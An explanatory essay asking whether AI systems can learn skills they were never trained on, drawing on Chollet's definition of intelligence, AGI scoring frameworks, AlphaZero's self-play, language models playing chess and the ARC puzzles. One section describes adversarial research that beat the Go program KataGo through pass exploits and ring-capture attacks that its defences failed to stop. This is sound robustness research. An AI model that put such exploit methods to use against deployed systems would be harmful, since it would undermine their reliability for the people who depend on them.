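# Can AI systems that beat humans at narrow tasks learn skills they were never trained on?

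## Specialised tools, general learners and what counts as an untrained skill

Machines have outperformed people at single tasks for centuries, and nobody has taken this as evidence of a general ability to learn. An electric drill makes holes faster and straighter than a person can by hand, but it cannot learn carpentry. For several decades, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers built systems that were similarly limited to one task. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could not play draughts. Current language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are harder to classify, because the same model can write computer code, draft contracts, translate and prove theorems. Whether such a model can also learn skills it was never trained on is a separate question, and people often confuse it with whether the model can do many tasks.

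A *narrow system*, such as a drill, is a machine or program that performs one task or a fixed set of tasks and cannot take on others until somebody rebuilds or retrains it. A *general learner*, such as an apprentice carpenter, can acquire many different skills, including ones its training did not cover. An *untrained skill* is the ability to do a task when training included neither that task nor close imitations of it. Most arguments about current AI concern systems that neither of the first two labels obviously fits.

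When a person has a skill, we infer a general ability, and we are mostly right to. The AI researcher François Chollet explains why in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a capacity that could have been used to learn other things too. A chess program can play equally well because programmers who understood the game built it, or built the procedure that trained it, so the intelligence it shows may be largely theirs. Chollet uses this to answer the common complaint that critics of AI move the goalposts whenever a machine masters something. He argues that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence, which took place in the researchers, with its product, the program.

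Superhuman skill at one task also does not show that a system is incapable of learning others. We know that a drill will never learn carpentry because no part of it changes with practice, not because it drills holes well. A language model does have parts that change with practice, and we cannot determine what it can learn just by looking at how engineers built it. We have to test it, and the test has to look for something other than a high score on the task in question.

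Having one skill, having many skills and being able to acquire new ones are different things. A pocket calculator has one skill. A phone with two hundred apps has many, but those apps don't make the next one easier to write. A six-year-old has few useful skills but acquires new ones much faster than any phone. In adults the three tend to go together, which is why a long list of accomplishments impresses us in a job applicant, but a machine can have many skills without being able to acquire new ones. Chollet made this point about the test collections of the late 2010s, which scored a program on many language exercises in the hope of measuring something general. Developers knew every exercise in advance and could prepare for each one, so a high total still measured a program's existing skills rather than its ability to acquire new ones.

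### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training sets these weights. In the first and longest stage, a program feeds the network text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The program then shifts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more likely. It does this for trillions of words from books, websites and computer code. Whatever the network learns about French grammar or the boiling point of ethanol, it learns because this reduces its prediction errors, without anyone entering it by hand.

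A network in this state continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They show it instructions paired with good responses, and they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning works especially well when a computer can score the attempts. Mathematics and programming are among the skills developers can train most intensively, because a computer can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests.

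After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Millions of people use identical copies, and what they type does not change the weights. A company may use their conversations to train a later model, but that is a new round of training.

A model with fixed weights can still learn things during use, because it computes each word from the whole session so far, including the instructions, any examples, its own earlier output and the results of any searches it has run. Suppose a user explains that in an invented language *tavo* means one boat and *ovat* several boats, gives two more such pairs, and then asks for the plural of *mirel*. A current model will answer *lerim*. It has found the rule (spell the word backwards) in the session and applied it to a new case without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It can extend well beyond word games, since the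 session may contain a technical manual or a record of forty failed attempts. The model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless the surrounding software saves a note and includes it in the next session. This software, called a *harness*, passes the model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

Either the company's training procedure or the finished model in use could be called the learner. Chollet's formal scheme separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it generates. In his example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is the intelligent system, and the finished network for one particular game is its output. A language model fits this scheme awkwardly because its weights are as frozen as that network's, yet it adapts within a session to tasks that the training procedure never posed. For the question of untrained skills,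 the model in use matters, because any company can add a skill by training for it, just as any toolmaker can design a new attachment for the drill.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's quarrel with ordinary tests of AI is that a developer can buy skill. With enough built-in knowledge or enough practice data, almost any method will reach a high score on a task that the developer knows in advance, and the score then reveals little about the system's capacity to cope with anything else. Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what it started with, how much practice it had, and how far the task departs from the practice. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the formula is:

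intelligence over a scope = the average, across the tasks in that scope, of (value of the task × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The *scope* is the set of tasks on which we judge a system. It contains the tasks that the system can learn to a sufficient standard and that somebody cares about, and a task's *value* is how much they care. Chollet acknowledges that this is subjective. He takes human tasks as the reference, and notes that people are specialised too. We are good at finding a short route between a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, and we can hardly handle shapes in four dimensions. He uses "general" to mean general across the range of things that people do.

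The remaining terms use an idea from the theory of computation, that the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that performs a task to the required standard is 1,000 symbols long. A system's *priors* are the share of those symbols that it supplies before practice begins. If the untrained system leaves only 200 symbols to be added, its priors are 0.8. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts, so storing an encyclopaedia barely raises a system's priors for juggling.

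*Experience* is the relevant and new information a system gets from practice, added up step by step on the same scale. Noise and repetition of what the system has already absorbed do not count. Repetition does count for a slow learner, because information it failed to absorb the first time is still new to it the second time.

*Generalisation difficulty* measures how much of the solution remains to be worked out, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have been perfect during practice. Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. During practice, the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if positive". The test point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", so the simple rule gets it wrong. A longer program, which stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one,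 gets it right. When the simplest program that worked during practice also works in the test, generalisation difficulty is zero, and success on the test earns no credit under this formula.

In an invented example, two systems reach the same standard at the same task. The first started with 0.8 of the solution, gained 0.15 through practice and worked out the remaining 0.05. The ratio of what it worked out to what it started with or gained through practice is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05. The second started with 0.1, gained 0.3 through practice and worked out the remaining 0.6, for a ratio of 1.5. A test of skill would score the two equally, but Chollet's measure scores the second nearly thirty times higher.

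Nobody can compute this number for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for designing tests and does not claim that it is the only correct account of intelligence. It still implies that a test score means little until one knows the priors and practice behind it.

Chollet also grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible position does not generalise at all, because nothing in the game is uncertain for it. *Local generalisation* is the ability to handle new examples of a known kind, as when software trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs correctly sorts new ones. *Broad generalisation* covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the designers could not have foreseen. A household robot that could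 make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have it. *Extreme generalisation* is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, before language models came into general use, he thought that living things were the only example of extreme generalisation and that arguably no AI system had reached even the broad kind.

At any of these grades, a situation may be new to the system but not to its developer. If software handles a photograph it has never seen, but the photograph is the sort its engineer had in mind, some of the credit belongs to the engineer. Chollet uses the term *developer-aware generalisation* for the stricter case in which neither the system nor its developer has met the situation before. This is the case that matters for language models, because the companies that train them study the well-known tests closely and have commercial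 reasons to prepare for them.

### Definitions that count breadth and level

Other definitions consider what a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it. Chollet recounts that in 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some seventy definitions from the literature into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their mathematical version adds up the reward an agent would collect across every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Learning affects this sum indirectly, since an agent that adapts slowly collects less reward. The sum does not account for prior knowledge, so Legg and Hutter would take high achievement across enough environments as proof of intelligence, whether the agent had learned the skills it needed or started with them.

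Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the "Levels of AGI" framework in 2023 to bring some order to discussion of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It rates AI systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, defined as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human players of the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow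 AI", while the chatbots of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI".

Morris and colleagues judge AI systems by their performance, not by the process behind it, as the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes. A skill that took a billion practice runs counts as much on their chart as one learned in a few tries. However, in the version of the chart that appears in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a general system must manage a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". The ability to learn is therefore one requirement among many in their framework, whereas for Chollet it is the only one.

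People can also disagree about where a system belongs on the chart. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues class current systems as "Competent" narrow AI, which conflicts with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account. Each description probably fits some of what these systems do, since a chatbot may match a typical professional at short essays and fall well below one at most other work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that a two-way split between narrow and general is too coarse, and they replace it with five degrees of breadth. Chollet also treats generality as a matter of degree.

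*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) has the most explicit scoring scheme. It defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and divides this into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and several kinds of memory. The list is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% would be AGI. As of October 2025, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58%. Newer models have since scored higher than both.

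*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average of this kind can hide a severe weakness. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for storing new memories would score 90%, but it could not carry lessons from one day to the next. The actual scores show a milder form of this problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the total more than doubled, while the scores for speed and memory retrieval stayed at 30 and 40 out of 100.

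Two imaginary systems show how the definitions differ. The first is a model that a company has trained on ten thousand office tasks until it does each one as well as a strong professional. Morris and colleagues would rank it high on both axes, though it would not meet their requirement to learn new things, and Hendrycks and colleagues would probably give it a good score. Chollet would want to see how it handled a task it had not been trained on. The second system knows almost nothing but can learn any unfamiliar card game in five hands. It would interest Chollet, at least within the scope of card games, but would score very low under the definitions based on breadth.

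I think both sides are reasonable. To find out which jobs a system can do this year, it makes sense to look at how many skills it has and how well it performs each one. Predicting what the same system might do next year, in a setting its makers never thought about, requires knowing how it acquires skills, and the range of skills it already has is weak evidence of that.

### Five checks

A claim that an AI system has taught itself something new can be wrong in several ways. Five checks catch the most common errors: whether the skill is new to the system, how much experience the system needed to learn it, where the solution came from, how reliably it works, and whether the system retains the skill.

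The check for **novelty** is whether the task, or one much like it, was in the training data. If it was, a good score may reflect practice rather than the learning of a new skill. Developers can filter out exact copies of test questions, but *lookalike training* is subtler. A developer who knows a test's format can generate thousands of similar problems and train a model on them. The model then does well on questions it has never seen, but it did all the learning beforehand. Tests that use fresh levels of a familiar video game have the same weakness. Chollet classes success on them as local generalisation, because the new levels are built in the same way as the old ones. Organisers usually guard against this with a *private test set*, a batch of tasks that they withhold from developers and the public. This works only if the private tasks differ in kind from the public ones. Outsiders can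 seldom inspect a commercial model's training data, so they often have to rely on what the developer tells them.

The check on *experience* compares how many attempts the system needed with how many a person would need, to rule out skill gained by brute repetition. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess after playing millions of games against itself, more than any person could play in a lifetime. A fair count includes unreported attempts, such as the runs that failed before the announced one. The comparison also needs a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same task under the same conditions. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework that builds on the Google DeepMind levels, existing tests lack robust comparisons with people.

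The check on the *source of the solution* is whether the system or a person worked out the key steps. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that the developers of such programs solve the puzzles in the abstract and write the answer into the code. The modern equivalents are a harness that breaks a problem into the right steps, or a prompt from someone who already knows where the answer lies. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raised the issue over a geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős that an internal OpenAI model had disproved. A good mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. The older model might have had the ability all along and needed better prompting, or the mathematician might have supplied some of the ability it lacked. We can only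 find out through a controlled comparison, using either the same prompts and harness with a different model or the same model with a plain harness.

A single success may be luck, particularly if the system had many attempts, so the *reliability* check tests whether the skill survives repetition and small changes to the task. Chollet defines skill as an average over endlessly many trials, though he allows using the minimum instead, and the choice matters a great deal in practice. A system that gets each step right nine times in ten will complete a ten-step job about one time in three, but a video of one successful run could still be convincing.

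The last check is **retention**, or whether the skill is still there next time. A false positive here is a skill that the model has while the manual or the worked examples are in front of it but loses when the session closes. Chollet's formal scheme does not cover retention because, for simplicity, it resets the learner between tasks, although he notes that one could extend it to lifelong learning. Retention comes in degrees. A model may start from nothing each time, it may start with notes that its harness saved, or its developers may write the lesson into its weights by further training. A mechanic who works from notes still knows how to fix the car, and there is no good reason not to allow a model the same, provided the notes are reported with the result.

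The checks cannot be combined into a single score. A model that learns an unfamiliar task in six attempts and forgets it overnight has still acquired a skill temporarily, but one that fails the novelty check has not shown that it acquired a skill, however reliably it performs.

### Is anything untrained for a model that has read the internet?

A sceptic may say that nothing can pass the novelty check, because language models have trained on a large part of everything people have written, and some web page touches on nearly any task. On this view, all apparent learning is recall.

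Very large training sets make accidental overlap with test tasks likely, and a test author may wrongly believe a puzzle is original. But reading about a task is different from practising it, and people also bring background knowledge to new tasks. Chollet draws on a theory in developmental psychology that infants start life with assumptions about solid objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Adults add decades of experience. If any relevant background disqualified a learner, a carpenter who took up boatbuilding would not count as having learned a new skill.

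A better response is to treat background as a quantity, as Chollet does with the priors term in his formula. The test designer then tries to make it small, or at least similar for everyone who takes the test. The designer can write tasks after a model's training has finished, invent rules that exist nowhere else, as in the boat example, or rely only on knowledge that any child has, as Chollet planned to do in his ARC puzzles. None of these methods brings the priors to zero, but they make it possible to say that two learners had roughly the same help and that one of them got further.

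Sceptics have a strong case for doubting that a skill is untrained when the training data is secret and the test resembles public material, so the skill's origin is best described as unknown.

### A new theorem and an old skill

The proofs that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026 test these distinctions, because nobody can dismiss the results as recall. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The statement, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that for a grid of two rows, *a b* above *c d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. Larger grids follow the same pattern with many more terms, over six billion for thirteen rows. Valiant conjectured that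 the permanent, unlike the determinant, has no method of calculation whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size.

Theorist Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the exact form of Anthropic's result. Computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid with only additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps for some constant *c*, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. Fortnow ranks this result, for now, as the year's most important in computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs that the proof-checking program Lean has verified line by line.

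No training data can have contained this proof, since nobody had one, but the skill that produced it was not new. Developers train their models intensively to prove theorems, and a checker such as Lean provides the automatic marking that reinforcement learning needs. NDTV reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, had already finished a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, working largely on its own for 11 days. The methods behind the November proofs were also partly familiar. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both proofs as a difficult compression step followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

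This does not diminish the mathematical achievement, which is evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read, and some evidence of breadth within the subject. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, his collected posts on the field, describes an earlier release, of 6 October, in which OpenAI published 372 results. They apparently came from the company's latest general-purpose internal model, rather than a system built for the purpose, with about three hours of heavy computing per problem. OpenAI had tried the model on some 4,000 open problems, so it solved roughly one in ten. That success rate, across number theory, geometry, analysis and computer science, is much better evidence of the model's reliability at mathematics than a single proof picked from the list would be.

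Solving any deep problem arguably requires learning something on the way, such as a new construction or a new way of looking at the objects, and this may be a kind of skill acquisition. The published proofs do not let anyone measure it, because they record the result but not how much the model had to learn to reach it. To test for a new skill, one would have to give the model a kind of task that its developers had not trained it on, count its attempts, and compare it with people who were equally new to the task.

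## AlphaZero: superhuman at board games and nothing else

A learner's attempts are easier to count with board games than with theorems, because every game has fixed rules and a definite result, and a program's makers can report how many games it played. Board games have also produced the modern AI system that most resembles the drill. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, a program that could play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but do nothing else. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours.

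### How self-play produces a player

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move and a number estimating the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the game's rules to explore possible continuations. During training it runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that the search has not tried often. When the line reaches a position the search has not examined, the network estimates its value, or the rules determine the exact result if the game is over. Afterwards, the share of visits each move received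 becomes the search's recommendation.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The simulations that begin with A keep running into trouble a few moves later, so the search spends 200 of its 800 visits on A, 480 on B and the rest elsewhere. It now recommends B at 60% and A at 25%. AlphaZero picks its move according to these shares, plays both sides of the game in this way to the end, and records who won. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

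loss = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c* × (sum of the squared weights)

Here *z* is the actual result and *v* is the network's estimate of it. If the network estimated +0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The middle term shrinks as the network's move probabilities *p* approach the search's recommendation *π*, so in the example, training pushes the network away from A and towards B. The last term, scaled by a small constant *c*, keeps the weights from growing too large.

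The procedure works because the search plays better than the network alone. It looks ahead, and the rules score finished games correctly. When the network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves for the network to imitate. The process uses no human games.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in December 2018, reports how AlphaZero performed against other programs after training. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught program.

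### One method, three players

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero from random weights for each of chess, shogi and Go, so no single copy plays all three. The copies share the same algorithm, the same type of network and nearly the same settings. The chess copy reads an 8 × 8 board and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, each of which moves a piece from one square to another. The Go copy chooses among 362 moves, which are placing a stone on any of the 361 points or passing. The chess copy therefore can't play Go, because it has no way to express a Go move.

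In Chollet's terms, the training method is the learner and each player it produced is a skill program. It is reasonable to call the method somewhat general, but it needed an enormous amount of practice. A human professional's lifetime total is hard to pin down, but a generous estimate is ten games a day for forty years, or 10 × 365 × 40 = 146,000 games.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Human lifetimes at 146,000 games |
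|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | about 300 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | about 160 |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | about 960 |

The Go figures come from the 2018 paper. The 2017 version gave 21 million games in 34 hours, as Yamashita (2019) noted in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a post to a computer Go mailing list. That would still be about 140 lifetimes of play. Training was this fast because 5,000 specialised chips played games in parallel, finishing roughly 1,400 chess games a second. At ten games a day, a person would need about 12,000 years to play as many chess games as AlphaZero did in training.

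The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaZero, which ended up far stronger than any person and needed fewer games than the full count to reach human strength. It overtook Stockfish, which was already well beyond human players, after about 4 of the 9 hours of training, or some 19 million games if it played at a steady rate. AlphaZero also had no teachers, books or other players' games to learn from, as people do. On the other hand, the count leaves out the 800 simulations it ran for each training move. None of these corrections is likely to close a gap of several hundredfold.

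### Beating a superhuman program by playing badly

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for elementary weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely.

Researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. Only the attacker learned, and only from its own moves, whereas in ordinary self-play a program learns to beat itself. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could feed any position to that network but did not look at its weights. The attacker started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

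The first attack exploited the computer scoring rules. The attacker left stray stones inside KataGo's territory and induced it to pass too early, which ended the game while the rules gave KataGo no points for that area. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

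After a second round of training, the attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go program's strength depends on how many positions it examines per move, called *visits*. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

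Although the attacker beat a program that beats every human, it was otherwise a terrible Go player and lost to human amateurs. People could also copy its method. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without any computer help on a public Go server. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs.

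KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker's win rate fell to zero against one of the new networks at 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

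- KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued and expanded. A newly trained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. A different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, won 91% against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing budget.
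- A different kind of neural network, in case the fault lay in the type that KataGo uses. Ring attacks beat it too.

These results are good evidence that a program can play Go at a superhuman level without learning the general rule that a ring of stones, like any other group, is captured once its last free neighbouring point is filled. A novice can learn this rule in a few minutes and apply it to rings of any shape. KataGo trained on many examples of such rings but failed again when the attackers changed the ring's size or what lay inside it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the opponent has the same blind spot and never exploits it.

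The results are compatible with KataGo being highly skilled. It still beats every human who plays normally, and finding the ring attack took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo had. People have blind spots too, and strong chess players fall into opening traps. But a professional who lost to a ring would be very unlikely to lose the next game the same way. The attackers succeeded partly because KataGo's weights stay fixed between games, so it could not learn from its losses.

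It is also unclear how far the finding extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues report that a concurrent team won 90% of games against an AlphaZero replica playing without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo. Wang and colleagues chose Go because they expected a program so far above human level to be unusually hard to exploit. That makes their success more worrying for other AI systems, though they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

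### Is a method that masters three games a general learner?

Defenders of AlphaZero can reply that the drill comparison fits each trained player but not the method that produced them, because DeepMind gave one algorithm the rules of three quite different games and got a world-beating player each time. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. DeepMind had developed the approach for Go, whose simple, symmetrical rules suit its kind of network. Chess and shogi were a real test of whether it would carry over, because they have many kinds of piece and long-range moves.

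AlphaZero's training method deserves a higher place on Chollet's scale than any of the players it trains, but it only works under conditions that few tasks meet. It needs the exact rules in advance, because the search uses them to work out where each move leads, to tell when a game has ended and to score it. The rules also have to run as a *simulator*, a program that plays out moves quickly, since playing 44 million training games of chess at a human pace would take too long. The result has to be a clear win, loss or draw, and both players have to see the whole board, which rules out poker in AlphaZero's original form.

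Tax offices and building sites lack the conditions AlphaZero trained under, because nobody can write down exactly how a taxpayer will react to a letter or replay the same week 44 million times. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of how a game responds to moves, so it could search without hand-coded rules, but it still needed something to practise on and a great deal of practice.

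In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's public account of the work, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggest that the program could master any game in which nothing is hidden from the players. They call this a step towards flexible AI systems, but concede that skilled AI systems often fail on "even slightly modified tasks".

### Language models against the specialists

Unlike AlphaZero, general language models learn about chess from text, and the same weights that write emails also choose the moves. Until recently they played badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) compared a range of models with players on chess.com, where the average rating is 611, and only one, OpenAI's o3, did better than the average user.

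By 2026 the leading models were much stronger. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against chess engines of known strength. In October they published the models' estimated ratings on the scale of Lichess, another chess website. At high reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. The median player with the FIDE Master title has 2470 on this scale and the median grandmaster 2730. The websites' scales differ, so the two years' ratings can't be compared directly, and newer models may already play better.

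Specialized chess systems remain far ahead. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the same paper gives a rating of 2987, without any search, to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero's approach. That is 786 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would score about one point in every 93 games against the network under the usual rating formula. Leela is even stronger with search.

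Bhaskar and colleagues also built a hybrid, called Queen, by connecting the Leela network to a small language model that had almost no chess training. They taught the language model to read the network's internal signals and explain its moves in English, and the combination reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster. When they left out the Leela network at an early stage of training, the rating fell from 1782 to 514 and the model lost every game. Novaknown compares that 514 with the finished Queen's 2697, which exaggerates the gap because nobody trained the version without Leela to the end. The early comparison still shows that most of the chess skill came from Leela.

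General models can play a wider range of games than any AlphaZero player. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models of February 2026 play one another at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of bluffing and accusation. The models could use no tools and had no special training for the tournament. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess but lost money at poker, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won. No AlphaZero player could have played poker or Werewolf. The models also had to work out which moves were legal, because the organisers did not list them, and a model that made four illegal attempts in a row lost the game. Weaker models made illegal attempts more often as games went on. AlphaZero does not have this problem because its software removes illegal moves before it chooses.

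Researchers still use specialist programs to judge Go moves. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests language models on Go positions and uses KataGo's evaluations to decide which moves are good.

### The five checks

A trained AlphaZero player constantly faces new positions, but only in the game it practised, so its skill is not an untrained one. The training method is more general, because DeepMind applied it to chess and shogi with settings it had largely worked out for Go. Language models almost certainly saw chess in training, since the web is full of recorded games and chess books, so their ability to play it is weak evidence that they can learn something new. Their makers have not disclosed how much chess training they had.

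**Experience.** AlphaZero fails this check by a factor of hundreds, even with generous assumptions about how much a professional plays.

**Source of the solution.** AlphaZero's best result is that it worked out its own strategy. People supplied the rules, the board encoding and the search procedure, but no strategy. During training, it discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself and played each of them frequently.

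AlphaZero is very consistent against ordinary opponents, and DeepMind got similar strength from every repeated training run. The attacks on KataGo suggest that this consistency would not hold against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. Language models are less consistent even in normal play. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first choice was a serious mistake 11% of the time, meaning that it cut the expected win rate by a tenth or more. If mistakes were independent, the model would get through forty moves without a serious mistake in about 1% of games.

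AlphaZero's weights do not change after training, so it neither loses skill nor gains any. Training starts from random weights for each type of game, so the 44 million games of chess did not make shogi any quicker to learn.

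## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: puzzles with rules never seen before

AlphaZero could play 44 million practice games because the rules of chess never change. Chollet wanted a test where that kind of practice would not help, so he wrote puzzles that each follow a different rule and gave the solver only a few examples of each rule. He published them in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released a harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025.

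### A hidden rule and a few examples

Each puzzle usually gives the solver two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule has turned the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply that rule to a new grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The solver has two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

In an invented and very easy example, the first grid is black except for two separate red cells and a blue block of four cells, and it turns into a row of three blue cells. The second grid contains one yellow cell and a green bar of five cells, and turns into a row of two green cells. The solver must then transform a grid with three separate red cells and a grey block of six. Both pairs fit the rule "count the objects, then draw that many cells in the colour of the largest one", so the answer is a row of four grey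 cells. The second pair is needed because the first alone would also fit the rule "always draw three blue cells".

A solver needs to know how to count and compare sizes, and that touching cells form one object. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) limits the required knowledge to objects, simple arithmetic and basic geometry, concepts that children typically acquire before age four. The puzzles use no language or facts about the world.

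People wrote all the puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared candidate puzzles and treated two as duplicates if a single program would probably solve both. The organisers withhold two sets of 120 puzzles. They use the "semi-private" set to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, and they keep the "private" set for their annual competition.

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report testing candidate puzzles on 407 volunteers. Attempts took a median of 2.3 minutes, and the volunteers solved 66% of the test grids they attempted in the final set. The volunteers' jobs, programming skill and mathematical background made no clear difference to how well they did. At least two people solved each puzzle, so ARC Prize's frequent claim that people can solve 100% of the puzzles is true of the volunteers as a group, but a typical person working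 alone would solve about two-thirds of them.

### What changed in December 2024

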